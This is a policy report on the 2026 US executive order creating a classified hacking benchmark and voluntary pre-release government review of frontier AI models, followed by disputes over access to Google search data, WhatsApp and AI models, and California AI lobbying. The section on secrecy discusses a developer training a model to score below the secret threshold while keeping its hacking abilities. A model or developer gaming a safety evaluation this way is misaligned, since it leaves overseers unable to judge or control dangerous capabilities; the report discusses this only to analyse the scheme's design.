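Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a scheme for such models. CISA helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks.

The scheme starts with a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that exceeds a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, though the wording is unclear about whether this means setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. Tom's Hardware takes it to mean setting the threshold, while Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects the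 director to make the final call on each model. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not reach it.

A developer can ask officials whether a model in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because it usually gets a model after those partners do. If the government had access for 30 days and the partners for another 30 before the public release, the public would wait 60 days.

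The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order gives two purposes for early access, promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing partners. A separate section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate", though it doesn't require developers to give them access.

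The order says that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not explain what happens if officials find a serious danger and the developer wants to release the model anyway. It also provides no appeal against a designation. A closing clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order, and neither could a bank left off the list of partners.

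### How 90 days became 30

The administration had considered tougher versions. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. Some officials wanted to make the review a condition of government contracts, according to unnamed sources in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*.

By May the draft was voluntary, but with a longer window. On 20 May Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that developers would share models at least 90 days before public release. The leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* instead allows access for "up to 90 days" before release to trusted partners, which makes 90 days a maximum rather than a minimum. The leaked text is better evidence than a summary, although Axios's sources may have seen a different version.

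Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying the order would get in the way of America's lead over China, CBS News reported. According to a Politico report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House adviser, opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Politico also reported another reason for the cancellation, that several chief executives could not attend.

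The order Trump signed 12 days later cut the window to 30 days but otherwise left section 3 almost unchanged. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window and the scheme's voluntary status, and that he and another official had pushed for the clause against licensing (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026)). But the leaked May draft was already voluntary and contained the same clause verbatim. If the source is right, Sacks had won those two points before Trump rejected the draft.

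Some in the industry may have wanted an even shorter window of 14 days. That figure comes from *Trump's AI Executive Order Lands Thursday With a 90-Day Pre-Release Window*, an article by the news aggregator PixelMind AI that names no company, and it remains unconfirmed.

The cut shows that the industry's allies had influence, but is weak evidence of regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would need to show that the shorter window harmed the public interest, and officials have not published how long a proper test takes. The industry was also divided. Musk and Zuckerberg got a shorter review than the draft proposed, but they did not get rid of the classified benchmark or the government's role in choosing partners.

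### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The order required a benchmark and a "voluntary framework" containing the practical rules. A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

On 4 August officials went through the final version with company staff at the White House. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios. The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details.

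It is less clear which companies have agreed to take part. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Her colleague Forlini (2026) describes them only as companies that may choose to participate. There is no public list of signatories, and a company's attendance at the meeting does not show that it signed up.

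Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). One source said in September that the government was basically relying on developers to know when they were making such a model.

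If these accounts are accurate, the framework's definition differs from the order's. The order's definition is based on how good a model is at hacking, whether or not its weights are public. The framework's definition excludes open-weight models but seems to cover any danger to national security. It's unclear how the NSA's classified score relates to these definitions.

The framework also requires high-security storage and detailed access logs during the 30 days, and limits employees' access to the model. Nolan thinks the limit may apply to the developer's own staff, which would be a heavy restriction because developers use their unreleased models for their own work. But the order mentions precautions against insiders as a condition of the government's access, so the limit may instead apply to the officials doing the review. Axios's short description fits either reading.

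Leaving out open-weight models spares their developers the review, but some of them told Nolan it could also hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The scheme therefore also doesn't cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for those models (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The government can't review a Chinese model before release unless its developer cooperates, and anyone can test it afterwards.

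The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

### The reviews of GPT-5.6 and Astra

The best-documented review happened before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, after 12 days of restricted access, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

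Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent officials a list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted the partners, and PYMNTS says the government approved them. If officials could remove names from the list, they were already deciding who got the model first, five weeks before they finished the rules for making that decision.

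Like OpenAI, Google and other companies were submitting their latest models to the government in June, and the White House was urging Meta to join them (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

Much less is known about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's own highest level of cybersecurity risk, so it very likely met the NSA's threshold. But published accounts of the release do not establish whether the NSA designated it, how long officials had it, or whether they asked for changes. Because designation depends on a classified test, outsiders cannot tell from the lack of public information whether officials reviewed the model thoroughly or at all.

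### Can a developer refuse?

Section 3 does not create a licensing system, because it does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, let officials refuse permission, or punish developers who release a model without it. Just Security argues that Section 3 could not lawfully have created such a system, because the order does not invoke a statute that would allow compulsory licensing, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

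But the clause against licensing limits only section 3. Another part of the order preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the order's promise and the department's action a "stark contradiction". The two are legally compatible if Commerce had the power it claimed. But it matters little to a developer deciding whether to cooperate which law the government would use against it.

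The government can also use its position as a customer to pressure developers, many of which sell to federal agencies. The Pentagon had already shown with Anthropic how far it would go in a dispute over terms. Officials could later give a contract to another company without mentioning the review. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

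The June directive is an imperfect example of punishment for staying out of a voluntary scheme, because Anthropic had told the government about its launch in advance but, according to officials, refused to withdraw the model when asked. The case suggests that cooperating before a launch does not protect a developer that refuses a later request. This probably makes companies more careful about refusing the government anything.

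The scheme would look truly voluntary if a leading developer declined a review, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences. Meta came closest to doing this, as it had not signed an agreement by 24 June. The White House urged it to join, but there are no reports that it penalised the company. Meta then attended the briefing in August.

The administration says the scheme is what the order describes, a way for willing companies to work with the government. Its supporters can point to the clause against licensing, Trump's refusal to sign the first draft, and the exclusion of open models. In September the White House also backed a one-page accord under which six companies promised to police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a move away from government scrutiny (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). But Lutnick used the language of licensing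 when he spoke of having helped to "approve" Fable 5.

For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the scheme probably works much like a licence. They make the closed models it was written for, and they have a lot to lose from a hostile government. It constrains a developer much less if that developer publishes its weights or has a weaker model.

Its voluntary form also protects it from legal challenge. One of Anthropic's customers could ask a judge to set aside an export directive from Commerce, but OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 at officials' request, so there was no order to contest.

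Critics who consider this licensing disagree about what to do. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, objects to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and thinks it could be more burdensome than Biden's rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants more formal oversight by a civilian agency and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to create it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to block a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow developers to go to court.

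### What needs to be secret

Publishing the benchmark would help attackers. If it consisted of specific flaws for a model to find and exploit, readers would learn which techniques the government can recognise and, by elimination, which it might miss. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, gives this as the reason for classifying the benchmark.

Keeping the threshold secret may also make it harder to evade. Nvidia designed chips to fall below the published export thresholds, and a developer that knew the NSA's test might similarly train a model to score below the threshold while keeping most of its hacking abilities. This risk is smaller in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that wants to avoid the test can stay out.

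Secrecy also prevents companies from planning. Unlike a chip designer, who can calculate a chip's TPP and know whether it needs an export licence, a developer cannot calculate its model's score on a test it has never seen. It may not know whether to allow for a month's delay until officials tell it, and Hickok suggests that even then, employees without a security clearance might not learn the result. Semafor pointed out that the choice would be particularly hard for companies outside the briefing, which would have to decide whether to join without having read the terms.

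Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat companies equally. If officials passed one developer's model in a week but kept a similar model from another for the full 30 days, outsiders could not tell whether the slower review had a good technical reason or the developer had annoyed the White House. The concern is practical because one of the main developers has spent the year in court against the Pentagon. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

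Congress could examine the scores in private, but the order does not require officials to send it even an unclassified summary. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has also stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings.

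The argument for classification also does not apply to the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the rules for submitting a model, and the White House has not claimed otherwise. An official told Axios only that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The government could publish the qualifications for trusted partners, the steps in a review and the number of models it has designated without revealing any test questions.

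### The value of being early

A trusted partner can repair its systems while its competitors wait, and a security company could use the time to build products around the new model. Partners might also advertise their status, since customers may take it as a sign of official approval. The value of early access depends on its length. Thirty days is enough to fix many flaws but too short to change a company's market position much, unless the same partners get early access every time.

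The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee access to the latest models before an election and denying it to the Democratic National Committee. The example is deliberately extreme, and there is no evidence of anything like it. But the order does not prohibit it, and the public might never find out, because officials do not have to publish the list.

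Smaller developers fear that the scheme will gradually come to favour their largest competitors. Three of those competitors commented on the draft framework, and only invited companies saw the final version. George Stigler's theory of regulation would predict a rule that keeps new companies out. So far the scheme does not fit that prediction well, because it puts the burden of review on the leading companies and leaves most smaller ones alone. That could change if government buyers, banks or insurers began to insist on reviewed models.

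### What allies get

The order does not mention foreign governments, so it neither makes them trusted partners nor prevents developers from sharing models with them. When Axios asked in August whether any foreign governments would qualify under the framework, the European Union declined to comment, Britain did not reply, and the White House would not discuss it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). In October, Conner still listed it as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments.

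Britain's access is the best documented. In July its AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks with important cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot switch these off, so the developers presumably cooperated. The tests took place before the framework was complete, so they do not show what it allows.

American developers and officials also have a practical reason to keep the British institute involved. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has had no permanent director since its last one resigned. But if the institute counts as a trusted partner, it would have to wait until the American government had finished its 30 days. To test a model at the same time as the NSA, it would need an exception, and none has been made public.

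The European Union is in a weaker position before a release. Its AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to regulators, but these reports come only after something has gone wrong. They do not help a European bank or ministry repair its software while American partners are using the model to repair theirs.

No published account describes an ally being refused access or delayed under the framework itself. The clearest interruption to allies' access came from the June directive. An ally that relies on an American model for cyber defence therefore depends on export decisions as well as the framework, and has no published assurance about either.

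## Platform owners that control data, models and access to users

Private companies can also deny competitors the data, models or access to users they need. Google holds years of records of what people search for and which results they choose, Meta owns WhatsApp, and OpenAI supplies models to companies whose products compete with its own. Courts and regulators have ordered Google and Meta to give rivals access. No authority intervened when OpenAI planned to cut off the coding tool Cursor from its models, and the two sides eventually made a new deal.

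A company may usually choose its customers, even if its refusal hurts a rival. Competition law can limit this freedom for dominant companies, but an authority normally has to prove both that the company is dominant and that it has abused its position. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts fixed duties on the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, and the European Commission can enforce those duties without first proving harm to competition.

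### Why AI assistants need search data

A language model's training data ends at a fixed date, so an assistant has to look up this morning's news. It sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from the top results to base its answer on. Developers call this grounding. Even a very capable model will often answer wrongly if the search returns the wrong pages.

A search engine finds pages in its index, an organised record of much of the web, and uses click data to help rank them. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first two results, open the third and don't return to the list, the third is probably the best. An engine with more users collects more of this evidence, which improves its results and attracts more users.

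Google has far more click data than its competitors. In 2024 Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's case against Google, found that it received nine times as many queries a day as all its American rivals combined. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google gathers in 13 months. The gap matters most for unusual queries. In a comparison of 3.7 million distinct phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and about 5% only on Bing, so for most of them Bing had no clicks to learn from.

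OpenAI asked Google in 2024 for access to its search results, and Google refused. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI was still years away from its goal of answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. Google's own models, by contrast, use FastSearch, a system that draws on Google's ranking signals, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*.

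### The American remedy

The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021.

On 2 September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ruled on remedies for Google's illegal monopoly in search. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google, but ordered it to give "qualified competitors" a one-time copy of some information from its index, such as the addresses of pages and when Google had last visited them. Google must also share some of the user data behind two of its ranking systems, though not its advertising data or the ranking systems themselves. For up to five years, it must sell competitors search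 results that they can use while they build their own engines.

A qualified competitor has to meet security standards, pose no risk to US national security, and show that it plans to invest in search and compete with Google. An AI developer such as OpenAI or Perplexity can apply even if it doesn't run a traditional search engine.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February, seeking stronger measures. Both appeals were pending that month, more than five years after the lawsuit began, and rivals still could not count on receiving the data.

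### What Google must share in Europe

The DMA has required Google to share search data with rival engines since March 2024. Google offered a dataset, but the search company DuckDuckGo complained that Google's privacy filter removed about 99% of queries, including nearly all the unusual ones. The Commission also concluded that Google's approach had failed. On 27 January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify what Google had to do, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ επιβάλλει στην Google αλλαγές για Android και Search* (2026), and it adopted two binding decisions on 16 July.

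One decision requires Google to share data on queries, clicks, the pages people viewed and the position of each result, for free and paid results, but not its algorithms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, based on the decision's full text, that rivals get daily records for five years at cost-based prices. The records give a user's location to the nearest NUTS 3 region, an EU statistical area that usually has 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants.

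AI chatbots qualify for the data if they offer search. A company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years in business or enough investment. It must also pass a security screening and an independent audit before it receives any data. Search Engine Journal notes that a chatbot company may use the data for grounding but not to train a general AI model or copy Google's results. The ban on training may be difficult to enforce, because inspecting a trained model does not show exactly which data its developer used.

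The European remedy gives rivals a continuing supply of click data, while the American one also includes part of the index. A chatbot company with only the European data still needs to build a search index or get access to one from a supplier. Bing and DuckDuckGo will therefore probably benefit sooner than a new assistant.

The other July decision concerns Android, Google's phone operating system, which about 60% of EU mobile users have. Google must let rival assistants respond to a spoken command, as its Gemini assistant does to "Hey Google", and carry out tasks inside apps, such as booking a taxi. This could matter more to some AI companies than search data, because an assistant is much less useful if it can't act on the phone.

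*EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data* (Pala, 2026) reports that Google must start sharing search data in January 2027 and open the Android features by July 2027. The decisions do not fine Google, but the European Commission can open a case that may lead to fines if Google disobeys them. Public reports show no court challenge so far.

### Privacy and free-riding

Google objects that the Commission is making Europeans' private searches available to companies they have never heard of. According to Bluewin's *Brussels Puts Pressure on Alphabet*, the company said the decisions risked "undermining important safeguards for the privacy and security of millions of Europeans."

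The concern is reasonable, because removing names does not make searches anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the queries of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people who shared her surname.

The Commission replies that its method has several layers of protection and that privacy experts helped design it. Google must remove account details, search histories and exact times, along with some rare or very long queries. AOL had grouped each person's searches together, which made people much easier to identify. Google may also assess whether a recipient poses a serious security or data-protection risk before sharing anything. This assessment protects users, but it also lets Google object to its own competitors.

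The queries that reveal the most about users are often the most useful to rival search engines. Any search engine can handle "weather Paris", but rivals need data on unusual queries, which are more likely to contain a name or an address. Rijo reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, wanted a filter that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries. The Commission rejected it, so Europeans accept somewhat more risk to their privacy in return for more competition. Google's interest in a strict filter is a reason to have someone else check how strict it needs to be, though its warning may still be right.

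Google also argues that rivals would free-ride on its investment. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Mehta in 2025 that the government's proposals, which went further than the final remedy, would amount to a forced sale of its search business. When Google appealed in January 2026, it said that sharing would discourage competitors from building their own products.

This objection is weaker in the United States because Mehta had found that Google kept its lead illegally. Some of the clicks came from phones whose makers Google had paid to keep rivals out of the default position. Mehta also narrowed what the government asked for, so that competitors would still have to do their own engineering. In Europe, the DMA applies without a finding of illegal conduct, and cost-based prices give Google none of the profit it could have made by selling the data.

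But users produced the clicks, and Google collected them as a by-product of a service it would have run anyway. Google is unlikely to stop recording clicks just because Bing can see some of them. Competitors also have to rank pages with their own software. Free-riding would have been a much bigger problem if the Commission had told Google to hand over its algorithms, since companies would then have less reason to develop new ones.

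### Meta closes WhatsApp to other chatbots

WhatsApp has a service that lets companies exchange automated messages with customers, such as an airline sending boarding passes. AI companies used the same service to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. OpenAI said 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way, according to *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026).

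In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about flights on WhatsApp, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT there. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their assistants, leaving only Meta's own, Meta AI. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* lists Luzia and Poke among the smaller companies that also lost access.

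Meta said chatbots sent far more messages than it had designed the system to carry and needed a different kind of support. It also had a commercial reason. WhatsApp charges businesses for many of the messages they initiate but usually lets them answer customers for free. A chatbot mostly answers messages, so the company running it can use WhatsApp heavily and pay almost nothing.

Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating how Meta built Meta AI into WhatsApp since July 2025, and it added the new terms to the case in November. In late December, before the ban took effect, it ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy. Brazil's authority also won an exemption for users in Brazil. The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December and told Meta in February that it intended to impose interim measures, temporary orders that apply while a case continues.

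In March, Meta let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp in Europe for a fee, reportedly between about 5 and 13 euro cents a message depending on the country. At those rates, a user who received 20 answers a day would cost the chatbot's owner roughly €30 to €80 a month, more than many assistants charge for a subscription. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

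The offer also weakened Meta's technical argument. A fee can pay for more servers or discourage heavy use, but if Meta could carry the messages for a fee, cost was a bigger obstacle than capacity. Limiting each chatbot's traffic would have dealt with overload more directly than banning one category of customer.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free replies. Meta had five days to comply and risked a fine of up to 10% of its global revenue, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* (Stan, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, June 2029. Meta said it would appeal, but an appeal does not automatically suspend such an order. Public reports do not show how any appeal ended.

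### Was WhatsApp essential?

The Commission considers Meta to have been dominant in consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. The Commission's legal case is easier because Meta had already allowed competing chatbots on WhatsApp. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that when a dominant company refuses access from the start, an authority generally has to show that competitors cannot do without that access. The standard can be lower when the company withdraws access it gave voluntarily.

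That distinction protects businesses that have relied on an open platform, but a company that expects to have to keep a service open forever may decide not to open it at all. Meta would have taken less legal risk by excluding chatbots from the beginning.

Meta denied that WhatsApp was an important route to customers for AI assistants. That claim is fairly plausible for OpenAI. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the 50 million people who used it through WhatsApp would have been about 6% of the total, even if all of them were active and had no other way to reach it. But a start-up that people know only as a WhatsApp contact could lose almost all its users without access. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's claim that access was unnecessary, along with its arguments about technical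 pressure and the fee.

Meta also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get a paid product for free, calling this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay." Meta has a point that large companies gain. Ribera spoke of Europe's roughly 6,700 AI start-ups, but half of the complainants were American AI companies, and the order does not distinguish between companies by size. Meta's rivals clearly wanted the regulator's help, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard that is weak evidence of capture, because the EU treaties require the Commission to protect competition and it published its reasoning in full.

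### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor lets programmers choose among AI models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then.

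OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives trust as the reason for pulling its models from Cursor. The post says that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI's violation was distillation. An admission under oath is much better evidence than what Anthropic published for its accusations against Chinese developers.

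The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said the cut-off date gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed. It also wanted to be sure that customers would follow its terms for Astra, which it was about to release.

The plan would have only partly protected OpenAI's models. Programmers could still have used them in Cursor by entering their own OpenAI account key or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. OpenAI could then have closed individual accounts, but Cursor's software would presumably still have handled the answers. Distillation is therefore a less complete explanation for the decision, though buying millions of answers through one large contract is easier than collecting them from separate users.

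OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding tool that competes with Cursor. The analyst firm IDC (2026) interprets the cut-off as a competitive move that would have strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI had a documented reason to distrust SpaceX and would also have gained from a weaker Cursor. Amazon is in a similar position with Anthropic, which it both supplies and competes with.

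Cursor's immediate loss would have been small. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, though he added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Losing future models would have been worse, because a tool that offers a choice of models is less attractive without one of the best. Anthropic instead promised more compute for Claude in Cursor. It had a strong reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, because it was renting compute from SpaceX, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month.

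OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. Grok Build will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, and the contract has stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

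Neither company has published the protections or the price, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI solved the problem it described in August. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses about the companies' motives. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling its shares to the public. SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product it had just bought, and may also hope to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. These guesses are unconfirmed, but all of them would give the companies reasons to deal with each other despite their leaders' feud.

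### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

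OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its engineers, and the AI company Cognition bought the rest of the business. Anthropic soon restored Windsurf's access to Claude, which suggests that it had been more concerned about OpenAI owning Windsurf than about the shortage of compute.

Cursor was treated much better than Windsurf. OpenAI waited until Cursor's sale was complete and gave 76 days' notice, while Anthropic acted against Windsurf on reports of a sale that never took place. The contract probably explains much of the difference. Cursor also had a rich owner with data centres to rent out, whereas Windsurf had little that Anthropic needed.

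No competition authority publicly intervened in either case, and intervention would have been hard to justify. OpenAI's models accounted for 5% of Cursor's traffic, so they were hardly indispensable. Windsurf depended more on Claude, but it could buy models from other developers. American courts are also reluctant to make even a monopolist deal with a rival, although ending a profitable arrangement can weaken the monopolist's defense.

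### How long access took

The dates show how much the remedies differ in speed:

| Dispute | Starting point | Access | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data, United States | Government sues, October 2020 | Judge orders sharing, September 2025; Google appeals | 4 years 11 months |
| Google's data, EU | Duty to share begins, March 2024 | Sharing due to start, January 2027 | 2 years 10 months |
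| WhatsApp, EU | Ban takes effect, 15 January 2026 | Commission orders access, 9 June 2026 | Almost 5 months |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | OpenAI gives notice, 28 August 2026 | New agreement, 2 December 2026 | Just over 3 months |

Five months is very fast for competition law. Kirkwood cites a study commissioned by the EU's competition department which found that investigations into illegal conduct take almost four years on average. The Google Shopping case took seven years to reach a decision and another seven to get through the courts. The Commission acted sooner against Meta because an interim order requires only a plausible case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. The Commission rarely issues such orders. Its 2019 order against the chip maker Broadcom was the first in 18 years.

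A chatbot shut out of WhatsApp for even five months can lose its users, and an order reopening WhatsApp cannot bring back people who have become used to Meta AI. The Italian authority avoided this by acting before the ban began. But an authority that acts early may be wrong, and if Meta eventually wins, it will have carried its rivals' messages for free for up to three years.

The American case was slow, and the market changed so much while it was in court that the data may now be most valuable to AI companies that barely figured in the original complaint. Those companies could still use it, because people continue to search for unusual things. The data comes too late for a start-up that closed in 2022 because its search results were poor.

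The DMA was supposed to be quicker because it already required gatekeepers to share data, but a gatekeeper can gain a lot of time while the details of a duty are unsettled. The law did not specify how much data Google could remove to protect privacy, and almost two years passed before the Commission opened proceedings to settle that.

Cursor kept its access throughout because its contract required notice and OpenAI was willing to negotiate. For a small company that depends on someone else's model, a long notice period is probably more useful than the right to complain to a regulator. Windsurf had less than a week, too little time to find another supplier for all its users, let alone get a court order.

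## Lobbying over frontier AI laws in California, Washington and Brussels

The disputes over search data and WhatsApp involved existing laws, but legislators are still writing most of the laws on frontier AI, so developers can try to influence the text. California has considered four important bills since 2024. Over the same period, Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI, and the European Union postponed part of its AI Act before it took effect. Developers were rarely united, and OpenAI and Anthropic often took different sides.

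### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent AI catastrophes. The original bill would have created a state division to oversee the largest models. Developers would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general could have sued them for poor precautions before any harm occurred.

In a letter that July, Anthropic asked legislators to drop the new division and to punish developers for catastrophes they caused, rather than let officials judge their precautions in advance. In August legislators did much of what it asked. They replaced the division with a smaller board, removed the threat of perjury charges, and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

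The amended SB 1047 applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, and to versions that someone else had spent $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to give the attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch off models they controlled. They could also have been liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

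Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied hard against the bill, according to The Signal (2024). OpenAI argued in a letter that it would drive engineers out of California and that such rules should come from Washington. Elon Musk supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, said it would harm innovation. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that the bill passed the state assembly by 49 votes to 15.

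Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this objection supports a broader law, which the bill's industry opponents did not want.

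Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started much smaller in January 2025, with protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster. After an expert group appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency, Wiener added requirements to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and, from 2030, undergo independent audits. Legislators removed the audits in early September, and Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later. Technology companies had long opposed compulsory audits as too burdensome, but the timing does not show that Anthropic asked for the removal. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing.

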